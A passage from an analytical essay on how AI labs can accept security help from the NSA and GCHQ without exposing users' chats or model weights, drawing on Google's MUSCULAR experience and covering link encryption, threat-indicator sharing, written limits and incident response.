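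That makes it hard to measure how much the labs depend on the agencies. They can hire their own specialists for routine security and use CAISI or private firms for ordinary model testing. They depend on the NSA mainly for secret knowledge about state hackers and for its judgment on discoveries too dangerous to publish. They also depend on the government's goodwill, which gives the NSA influence even over a lab that needs no help, regardless of how good the agency's advice is.

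### Britain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and says it helps businesses, the public sector and individuals protect online services. It is an obvious source of help for Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, but GCHQ was also the NSA's partner in tapping Google's links.

An American lab that distrusts the NSA can still get general security advice from CISA, a civilian agency, but a British lab has no national cybersecurity agency outside GCHQ. Model testing in Britain is more separate from GCHQ, because the AI Security Institute, which has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release, belongs to the government's science department.

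The encryption episode showed how much Britain's NCSC relies on its American partner. On December 3 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, and said that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

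The NCSC also pointed British organizations to the American advisory and to its own timetable for moving to post-quantum methods. It could therefore tell companies in Britain that the danger was real and, in general terms, what to do about it. Whitehouse's answers suggest that it was up to the NSA whether to tell the public more.

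## Does Google's experience apply to AI labs?

Google's experience applies most closely to people's conversations with chatbots, because MUSCULAR also collected users' communications. It applies less well to model weights and to knowledge of unreleased abilities. An intelligence agency in the lab's own country can usually use a model, or get early information about it, by paying or asking, so it has a reason to collect secretly only if doing so gets it something more.

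Hardly anyone seems to have compared Google's experience with the position of AI labs. Writers on AI cite Snowden's leaks mostly to warn about what governments could do with AI. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*, for example, argues that AI could take the mass surveillance Snowden revealed "to an entirely new level". Writers on lab security mostly worry about foreign spies. The comparison between MUSCULAR and the labs' networks is therefore an inference from the public record, and nobody has published evidence that the NSA or GCHQ has tapped an AI lab.

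### Users' conversations

An agency that knows whose chats it wants can demand them from the lab. In a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI promised to give governments users' data only under valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. In its reports, OpenAI divides legal demands into two kinds. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what people typed or uploaded and the model's answers. Non-content requests are for details such as names, email addresses and payment records.

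| Requests to OpenAI | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earliest ones from its report on the second half of 2024. Content requests grew elevenfold between those two periods. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts.

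Anthropic received far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, governments sent it two content requests, both of which it answered with data, and 20 non-content requests, of which it answered seven. In the first half of the year, it received none of either kind.

These counts leave out national security orders, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, so both may have received none.

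A company can count only the requests it receives, so Google could not have included MUSCULAR in a report like this. If an agency secretly tapped an AI lab's cable, the lab would likewise publish figures that omitted the tapping, believing them to be accurate.

Agencies can also buy data. The ACLU and other groups told a federal judge in June 2026 that government agencies collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). OpenAI's policy seems to rule out selling chats to an agency, but other companies may hold copies, such as the developer of an app that passes its customers' questions to a lab's model.

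Demands work well when the agency knows whom it is interested in, and purchases work well when it can find a seller. A tap also lets it search the chats of people it has not yet identified, without giving the lab a chance to object. MUSCULAR had the same advantages in 2013.

AI may make such a collection more useful than it was then. NSA analysts complained in 2013 that old Yahoo mail was diluting their work. David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said at a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" but that AI could help analysts get "to the nuggets" faster (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a government looking for messages about a dissident. A search for the dissident's name misses every message that doesn't contain it, while an AI could read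 all the messages and pick out the relevant ones. The amount of irrelevant material therefore gives ordinary users less protection now than it did in 2013.

### Model weights

The published documents do not show that MUSCULAR targeted Google's trade secrets. The NSA tried to discard the data from Google's web crawler, which a spy interested in the search business might have wanted to keep. So the episode is not a precedent for an agency stealing a company's most valuable technology.

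The American government also has easier ways to use a lab's models. The Pentagon awarded $200 million AI contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, and Anthropic's model reached classified networks through a partnership with the software company Palantir. If one lab refuses a use, an agency can try another lab. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, xAI agreed to let the department use its models for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, a senior defense official cited by Transformer, said OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle.

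Still, a contract usually lets the government use a model only on the company's terms. If the NSA stole a copy, it could remove the safeguards and keep using the model after a dispute with the lab, and the lab would never learn what the NSA used it for. Parts of the NSA have already lost access to Mythos 5 once, so it is easy to see why the agency would want a copy that nobody else can switch off.

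Stealing a model would have large drawbacks for an intelligence agency, though. Labs replace their best models every few months, so the agency would have to keep stealing. It would also need a lot of computing power to run the copy, and it would have to run it without the lab's engineers. If the theft was discovered, the agency would probably lose the cooperation of every other lab. An allied agency such as GCHQ might weigh these drawbacks differently, because Britain has less power over American labs than the US government does. But nothing suggests that any agency has tried to steal a model from a lab in its own country.

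### Unreleased abilities

A lab may know for months that an unreleased model can break into computers or design a better attack on encryption. An agency would want to know too, and for now it mostly has to ask the lab. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*, George Osborne, a senior OpenAI executive, said in June 2026 that the company would let the government assess its models before release, under that month's executive order.

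Events later that month showed how much weight a government request can carry. On June 12 the government directed Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eWeek describes this as an ultimatum with a 90-minute deadline. Bernama reported that Anthropic had to cut off everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request (Whitford, 2026, *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*), but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

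With that much influence, an agency rarely needs to spy to learn what a finished model can do. It has more reason to spy on work that a lab has not disclosed. The June order lets developers decide whether to come forward, so an agency that suspected a lab of holding something back might want to check.

Labs also have research secrets that no test of a model would reveal. RAND calls these algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Much of this knowledge is in researchers' messages and documents, which are more like the email that MUSCULAR collected than like a file of weights. But US surveillance law treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so the NSA would face more restrictions if it deliberately targeted a US lab than if it searched a foreign cable for someone else's address.

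### Training runs that span several sites

Google's links were exposed because it kept copying data between buildings over long cables. AI labs now have an additional reason to do this, because the largest training runs need more power than a single site can supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and that the companies have not disclosed how far apart these are.

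The usual method, called data parallelism, works like this with two sites:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on a different part of the data, which changes the weights.
3. The sites exchange what they have learned and combine it, so that both copies match again.
4. They repeat this until the training ends.

Someone who could read the traffic on the cable would see the exchanges in step 3. If the sites sent each other their complete weights, one exchange would contain the whole model. If they sent only the changes, the eavesdropper would need an earlier copy of the model and every change since.

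The amount of data would not have been much of an obstacle even for MUSCULAR. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The British site's expanded equipment could take in about 20 gigabits a second, so it could have copied all of them in about 13 minutes if the traffic was unencrypted and all of it passed through the site.

Newer training methods let the sites synchronize much less often, in some cases 500 times less often, according to Kryś and colleagues. The startup Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 over the ordinary internet, with sites synchronizing only once every 38 minutes. This reduces the traffic a lab has to protect, but each exchange can still cover the entire model.

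Microsoft has built the best-documented network of this kind. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network that joins the company's AI data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin to other sites, and reports that Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. The network carries work for OpenAI, according to TechInformed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft for NIST, uses Microsoft's network as its example of training across several data centers and warns that attackers can target such connections and intercept the traffic.

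### Are the links encrypted?

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention encryption, but its general documentation does. *Define network encryption requirements* explains that Microsoft uses a standard called MACsec when traffic on Azure, its cloud service, travels between data centers outside physical boundaries that Microsoft controls. MACsec is a form of link encryption, in which the network devices at each end of a cable encrypt and decrypt the traffic. A 2023 answer on Microsoft's support forum, *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?*, adds that MACsec is on by default for all Azure traffic within and between regions.

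Traffic on the AI network is probably encrypted, since the network is part of Azure. If so, a tap like MUSCULAR on the cable between Atlanta and Wisconsin would collect nothing readable. Equipment that encrypts at these speeds is also no longer hard to buy. Cisco sells a router for linking AI sites that it says can encrypt traffic at the full speed of the line, using methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

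The closest technical match to Google's old links is the private circuit that a customer leases to connect its building to a cloud. Microsoft's version is ExpressRoute, and in its usual private form Microsoft does not encrypt the traffic. On a more direct version, Microsoft offers MACsec encryption, but it is off by default and the customer has to supply the key. Customers who get their circuit through a telecommunications company cannot use MACsec on it, although they can add other encryption.

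A lab could therefore repeat Google's mistake by assuming that a private line is safe. Google's cloud customers need to take similar care, because the MACsec option on their connections protects only the link into Google's network (Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*). Google recommends adding further encryption. A competent lab would probably do so anyway, but little is public about how OpenAI and Anthropic protect the traffic between their sites.

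Some specialists doubt that even encryption can make a long link safe from a leading state. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted rules for reaching the highest of RAND's five security levels. They would require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites. They list as an open question whether this would be enough, and they would keep any system that handles the most sensitive weights inside a single building. Large amounts of data would have to move between such buildings on encrypted drives, which might make training across several sites impractical.

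### Rented computers and sites abroad

A tap on a cable reaches only the data that crosses it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, points out that in treaty monitoring of AI data centers, a tap on the connections between racks of computers misses whatever stays inside a rack. Whoever controls the computers can see much more, and many AI labs rent theirs from other companies.

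Google owned the buildings at each end of its links, but a lab that rents its computers also has to trust their owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that in an ordinary rented system, the prompts, answers and weights are all readable in the computer's memory while the model runs. The machine's operator can read them, and so can an intruder with enough control over it. A government could also give the operator a secret order, and Congress exposed more kinds of businesses to such orders when it extended Section 702 in 2024.

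Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and on the connections between chips, using keys the operator doesn't have. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, tested it on a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Well-configured systems lost only 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering users. They lost 10 to 13 percent when training models, all of it from encrypting the traffic between chips. A 100-day training run would take at least ten days longer, which a lab racing its competitors might not accept.

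Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead but did not test whether it works. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial versions don't claim to stop physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap if the attacker is a government with access to the building.

Legal protection also depends on where a cable is. Microsoft's new network is in the United States, where the government generally needs authority under FISA to collect from a cable. A lab that serves users from data centers abroad may send copies of their chats over foreign cables, where the rules on the NSA are looser and the local intelligence agency has its own powers. Little is public about how the labs connect their overseas sites. If they copy chat histories between continents for the reasons Google copied mail, those links deserve the most suspicion.

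### The case for relying on the agencies

China's intelligence services cannot sign a contract with OpenAI or ask Anthropic for early access, so theft is their main way to get an unreleased American model. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world. He wrote that an adversary could match years of work and enormous spending by stealing one file.

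War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites extensive evidence of Chinese efforts to steal from the technology companies that build AI models, and Google lost source code to intruders from China in 2009, when AI was worth far less. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, goes further and says that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't check that claim, and it is too sweeping to accept on one firm's word, but the labs are in danger of theft even if it is wrong.

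The labs are not ready for such an attacker. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most of them at security level 2 or 3 on RAND's scale and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, has called for a national program to make level 5 possible (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

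Some of what the labs need is hard to get without a government. Thiergart and colleagues give several examples, including background checks deeper than a private employer can carry out and encryption devices that the NSA certifies for government use. They drew on NSA guidance for the rule about two encryption devices. Their list of contributors includes Rob Joyce, who used to run the agency's cybersecurity work, and Eric Grosse, who oversaw the encryption of Google's links. Grosse's involvement suggests that he still thought former NSA officials were worth working with, even though he knew what the agency had done to Google.

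The NSA's interests also align better with a lab's when it comes to protecting model weights than they did with Google's when it came to protecting email. The NSA gathered intelligence from the unencrypted links between Google's data centers. It has less to gain from poorly guarded weights, because the American government can already use the models under contract and China could steal the weights and use them as a weapon. An NSA specialist who finds a flaw in a lab's protection of its weights therefore has good reason to report it.

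Finally, one episode of collection abroad does not show that accepting an agency's defensive help exposes a company to surveillance. Refusing help would not have protected Google, because the access point in Britain was already running when the company asked the NSA for assistance. Without the NSA, Google would have known less about the Aurora intruders, and GCHQ's equipment would still have copied its traffic. Encryption solved that problem, and Google could use it whether or not it worked with the NSA.

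### The case against

The NSA's spying and defense missions still conflict. In 2010 the agency at least had a separate directorate for each. Its present cybersecurity directorate, which deals with companies, focuses on both intelligence collection and cyberdefense, according to Defense One. If a lab shows this directorate its network, the people who see it, or their colleagues, may have a use for its weaknesses. The NSA's current reorganization might change this arrangement, but all of the new centers will still answer to one director.

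Secrecy also weakens the reassuring parts of Google's story. There is no public evidence that Google's information helped the NSA with the tap, but the agency would almost certainly have classified any such evidence. The courts have let it refuse even to confirm that it had a relationship with Google. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, argues that classified work could make government abuse of AI much harder to detect. The post is about how officials use a model, but its argument applies equally to what they do with a lab's security files. It also means little that MUSCULAR is the only well-documented case of its kind, because it became public through one contractor's leak and similar cases could still be secret.

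A lab also has more to lose than Google did. RAND calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company and warns that whoever gets them has almost unlimited ability to abuse them. Google could change a stolen password, and it could encrypt future email even if the NSA kept older messages. A lab has no comparable remedy once its weights are copied. A description of its network could therefore help an intruder do more lasting damage than a description of Google's would have in 2010.

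The labs' relations with Washington are worse, too. Google had no serious quarrel with the American government when it asked for help. Anthropic has been in court with the Pentagon, and the government forced it to take two models offline at very short notice. No one has reported that an agency used its knowledge of a lab's defenses in a dispute like that. But a company suing the government has good reason to hesitate before giving another part of that government a list of its weak points.

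These objections don't outweigh the danger of foreign theft, which is more immediate and more than the labs can handle alone. They matter most where an agency would benefit from leaving a weakness open. A lab can fairly readily take the NSA's advice on guarding its weights, because both want to keep China out. It should be warier of the agency's advice on the links that carry its users' conversations. If the NSA reviewed those links and raised no concerns, the lab could not tell whether they were safe or whether the agency had found a weakness and chosen to leave it open.

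## How can an AI lab accept an agency's help and still protect itself?

A lab can take an agency's warnings while revealing little about its own network, have people with no stake in spying check the agency's advice, and encrypt the traffic between its buildings. Of these three measures, only encryption would have stopped the NSA and GCHQ from reading the traffic on Google's links. The first would have limited what the NSA learned from Google directly, and the second would have made Google less dependent on the agency.

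### Encrypting every internal link

Encryption protects a lab whether or not it trusts the agencies. The lab first needs a complete list of its links, including leased circuits, cables abroad and connections to rented computers. It should then encrypt the traffic on every link with keys that only its own machines hold, so that a cable operator has no keys to hand over.

Google could have protected the traffic between its data centers without knowing about the tap. If it had encrypted those links in early 2010, when it strengthened Gmail's encryption for users, the NSA and GCHQ would have lost about three years of readable traffic, because they were still collecting it in January 2013.

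Encrypting internal traffic mainly takes computing power and engineers' time. Google needed more than a year to finish encrypting Gmail's. A lab that is building new data centers can install the encryption equipment from the start, which is easier than adding it to a network already in use.

### Sending traces of attacks, not network plans

A lab can receive warnings without giving anything back. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a federal program, Automated Indicator Sharing, that sends technical signs of attacks directly to participants' computers. Most of these signs come from government agencies, and some originate in classified operations. A lab can load them into its detection software without describing its network to anyone.

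The 2015 act defines what a lab can safely send when it reports an attack. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a security weakness. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, gives examples such as malware found on a network, the addresses of the servers controlling it, and a description of the types of files stolen. The full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive and bulk network logs probably fall outside the definition, but traces of the attack extracted from them qualify. Before sharing an indicator, the lab must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

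The U.S. Code lets agencies use indicators only for cybersecurity, to identify a weakness or the source of a threat, to deal with specific threats of death or serious harm, to protect children, and to investigate certain crimes, including espionage and theft of trade secrets. General foreign intelligence is not on the list, but much of the NSA's work on foreign hackers would count as identifying the source of a threat. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the agency had learned of a flaw from a company's report or found it independently.

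Information that a lab reports to a civilian agency can still reach the NSA. The law bars the president from choosing the NSA to run a second system for receiving indicators. But the Department of Homeland Security must automatically forward what it receives to several other departments, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. A lab should therefore write every report assuming that the NSA will read it.

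Google had no such law in 2010. A rule against sending network configurations would have removed much of the suspicion that Google's information helped the agencies decode its traffic, but it would not have stopped the tap. Such a rule also makes an agency's advice less specific, because nobody can assess a company's defenses from malware samples alone. A lab can hire a private firm for that assessment.

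*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap measure keeps the act's protections in place until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035. Without an extension, companies will lose the act's specific protection against lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure. The act does not specifically mention AI. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms, so it might not cover a rival that distills a lab's model through ordinary accounts.

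### Putting limits in writing

The labs already have a template for a written agreement. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats to their models. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all for safety and security. For instance, a company may use the information to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems.

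A contract with the NSA could follow the same pattern. It could list the permitted uses of the lab's material, name the offices allowed to see it, set a date for destroying it, and forbid passing it to anyone who collects intelligence.

Such terms are hard to enforce if the agreement is secret, because a lab may never learn that the agency has broken them. The White House order of June 2 calls for limits on how agencies use models that labs share, but gives companies no right to enforce those limits in court. The public cannot judge the limits. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House planned to reveal the details only to a select group of companies. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid the dispute over that secrecy, according to Hale's (2026) *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

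The 2015 act is somewhat stronger, because it requires penalties for officials who knowingly break the rules and a way to audit how agencies handle indicators. A lab could ask for similar terms in its contract, such as regular checks by the NSA's inspector general and a report to a lab lawyer with a security clearance. The lab's strongest remedy for a breach is to stop cooperating, but it can use that remedy only if it discovers the breach.

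Written limits would probably not have protected Google from the tap. The 2010 arrangement reportedly excluded users' email, and GCHQ's equipment copied that email anyway. To prevent this, Google would have needed the NSA to promise that neither the agency nor its partners would collect Google's internal traffic anywhere. The NSA would almost certainly have refused, and the officials negotiating with Google might not have known that the program existed. Google would have learned little from a refusal, because the agency would avoid such a promise whether or not it had a tap.

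Negotiating also takes time, which a company under attack does not have, so a lab should settle the terms before it needs help.

### Checking the agency's advice

A lab can ask security specialists with no intelligence mission to review the same systems as the agency, then compare the two sets of results. This is most useful for catching what the agency left out. If the NSA recommends twenty improvements but doesn't mention an unencrypted cable, an independent reviewer should notice the omission.

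A reviewer at Google would have pointed out a risk that the company's security executives already suspected. An outside report might have persuaded management to approve the encryption project before 2012, though that is a guess.

An outside reviewer without a clearance cannot read classified advice, so the lab should ask the agency for unclassified recommendations. Hiring a reviewer also lets more people learn the network's weaknesses. After Aurora, Mandiant told the government what it had learned, so a lab's contract with a private firm should specify who else may see the firm's findings.

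### Using several sources of intelligence

More sources of information about the intrusion would have helped Google. If Google and the other victims had already had a way to compare malware, they might have seen within days that they faced the same attackers. Google would then have needed less help from the NSA, although the MUSCULAR tapping would have continued.

AI labs now have such a channel in the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The forum also plans to try sharing with non-member labs. The joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against Chinese theft will also run through the forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

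Companies can also report attacks to CISA, a civilian agency. A CISA fact sheet (2025) lists what the agency may do with a company's report, such as warning other victims, sharing ways to detect the attackers and disrupting the infrastructure they use.

A lab that shares information with other labs may reveal a breach to its competitors. The forum says it has built legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and prevent antitrust violations. It is also looking into sharing information with governments, so members should find out what it would pass on.

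These sources may be less independent than they look. If CISA, a private firm and another lab all warn about the same server, they may all have heard about it from the NSA.

### Keeping records for the board

A lab should record every contact with an agency, including who took part, what each side provided, and whether the lab acted voluntarily or under an order. It should also give its board a regular summary. If people later question the agency's conduct, the lab can quickly find out what it gave the agency.

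In October 2013, such a record would have let Google compare everything it had given the NSA with what appeared on the leaked slides, though it would not have revealed the tap itself. Google may have kept one, but nobody has published its internal files.

Executives who attend a classified briefing usually cannot repeat it to directors who lack clearances, so the summary may have to leave out what was said. The record would be valuable to foreign spies. The Aurora intruders reportedly reached Google's database of surveillance orders, so a lab should keep the record off its ordinary network and limit who can read it.

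Clearances can also put too much responsibility on one person. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA chief on OpenAI's board, can help the company understand the agency, but a company with such a director should have at least one other director review its dealings with the NSA.

### If a lab finds an intruder

Suppose a lab notices that an engineer's laptop is contacting an unfamiliar server. Its investigators find a hidden remote-control program and signs that someone has copied training code and tried to access the model weights. They suspect a foreign government and decide to call the NSA.

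The lab should first file the traces with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to guidance from DHS and the Justice Department, a company that shares them with another agency first doesn't get the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits, even if that agency immediately forwards them to DHS. Once the lab has filed the traces with DHS, the protection can also cover indicators it shares with the NSA while discussing those traces.

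In the first week, the exchange with the NSA could look like this:

| Subject | Send | Hold back | Ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malware | Samples and the names of its files | Copies of whole disks | Signatures for finding related malware |
| The attackers' servers | Addresses and times of contact | Bulk traffic logs and lists of internal addresses | Other servers the group uses |
| The way in | The deceptive message or software flaw | Network diagrams and weaknesses the attackers did not use | Other methods the group has used |
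| The theft | The types of files taken | Weights, source code, users' chats and test results for unreleased models | The group's likely identity and aims |

The attackers already know nearly everything in the "Send" column, so sharing it reveals little. Much of the material in the "Hold back" column could help a new intruder or is what the attackers were looking for.

If the attackers used an unknown flaw in commercial software, the lab should tell the software's maker the same day. The maker could then begin fixing the flaw without waiting for the NSA to decide whether to exploit it.

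The lab should also ask the NSA to confirm in writing which offices will see the material and that they will use it only for defense. It should ask for the signatures in a form its engineers can use without security clearances. It should also ask whether the agency recommends encrypting any of the lab's links, because the agency will find it harder to leave the subject out if asked directly.

The NSA may reply that it needs a network diagram to find the attackers' other ways in. The lab could instead run the agency's signatures itself and report any matches. If that fails, it could show a specialist the affected part of the network without handing over a copy. When thieves are still copying the weights, speed matters more than secrecy, so the lab may reasonably reveal more about the machines involved. Afterward it should change whatever passwords and addresses it disclosed.

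The FBI may soon contact the lab as well. Google reportedly kept the bureau away from its technical logs while working with the NSA, but today the Department of Homeland Security would automatically send the traces to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. The lab could still decline to hand over its full logs unless it received a legal order.

### Proposals for a shared body

Rebecca Hersman makes the most detailed recent proposal, an AI Threat Fusion Center, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that labs and agencies have no permanent channel for classified information about the misuse of AI. Her example is the June 2026 dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which began with what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak and ended when the company reached an agreement with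 the government and restored access on June 30.

In her plan, labs would report suspicious activity, dangerous prompts and answers, evidence of foreign targeting, and what their models can do. They would not provide proprietary information or logs that identify users. The agencies would contribute intelligence. Staff with clearances would combine it with the labs' reports, then write versions without the most secret details so that more people at the labs could use them. The center would start with biological threats and could expand to others.

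Several of her safeguards address the problem Google faced. The center would stay separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, companies would help govern it, and officials could not use the shared data to punish those companies. If Google had worked with such a center in 2010, people would have had less reason to suspect that the information it shared helped the tap.

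Hersman wants the center to draw on the NSA and CIA but does not decide where in the government to put it. If it were inside an intelligence agency, its separation from the collectors would depend on internal rules that outsiders could not check. The capabilities of a lab's unreleased model are probably what the NSA's collectors would most like to learn about. A center that begins with biological threats would also do little at first to stop anyone from stealing weights.

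The center would also be slow to build. Hersman expects only US citizens would get clearances, which would exclude many of the labs' researchers. Congress might also have to change export control laws, which may make it risky for a lab to report some dangerous findings. The center seems worth trying for threats that the labs cannot understand without classified intelligence, provided an agency with no spying mission runs it.

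The government has had trouble with simpler projects. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing center for AI security (AI-ISAC). The plan gave the job to three civilian bodies, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a CISA official still described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the sharing centers that industries already have. That makes sense for ordinary intrusions, since labs face much the same malware as banks do.

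Work on software flaws has moved faster. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities. The government's clearinghouse for these flaws is called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called official promises about it overblown but said it could help organizations decide what to patch first. In August an industry group that includes Nvidia announced plans for its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

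In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that CISA was involved. If CISA loses influence, labs will have a weaker civilian alternative to the NSA. For now, the Frontier Model Forum is the most practical place for the leading labs to compare attacks, because it is already working and its members have agreed on how they may use what they learn.

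### Orders the lab has to obey

A lab can publish counts of the legal demands it receives, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This takes little effort and lets the public see when demands grow, but it would not have exposed the MUSCULAR tap. Labs could also report how often they voluntarily give agencies information. If Google had done this, the public would have known that it was cooperating with the NSA in 2010, but not the details.

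A lab can also contest an order in court, as one provider successfully did in 2023. Google could not have challenged MUSCULAR in court before October 2013 because it did not know about the program. A case costs money and may damage relations with the government, and secrecy rules may prevent the lab from telling its users about the case.

Technical measures can't protect stored chats from a lawful order served on the lab, because the lab can read them. The lab can reduce what it has to hand over by storing less and deleting chats sooner, but it then has less evidence when it investigates misuse of its models. A court can also order it to keep data it would otherwise delete.
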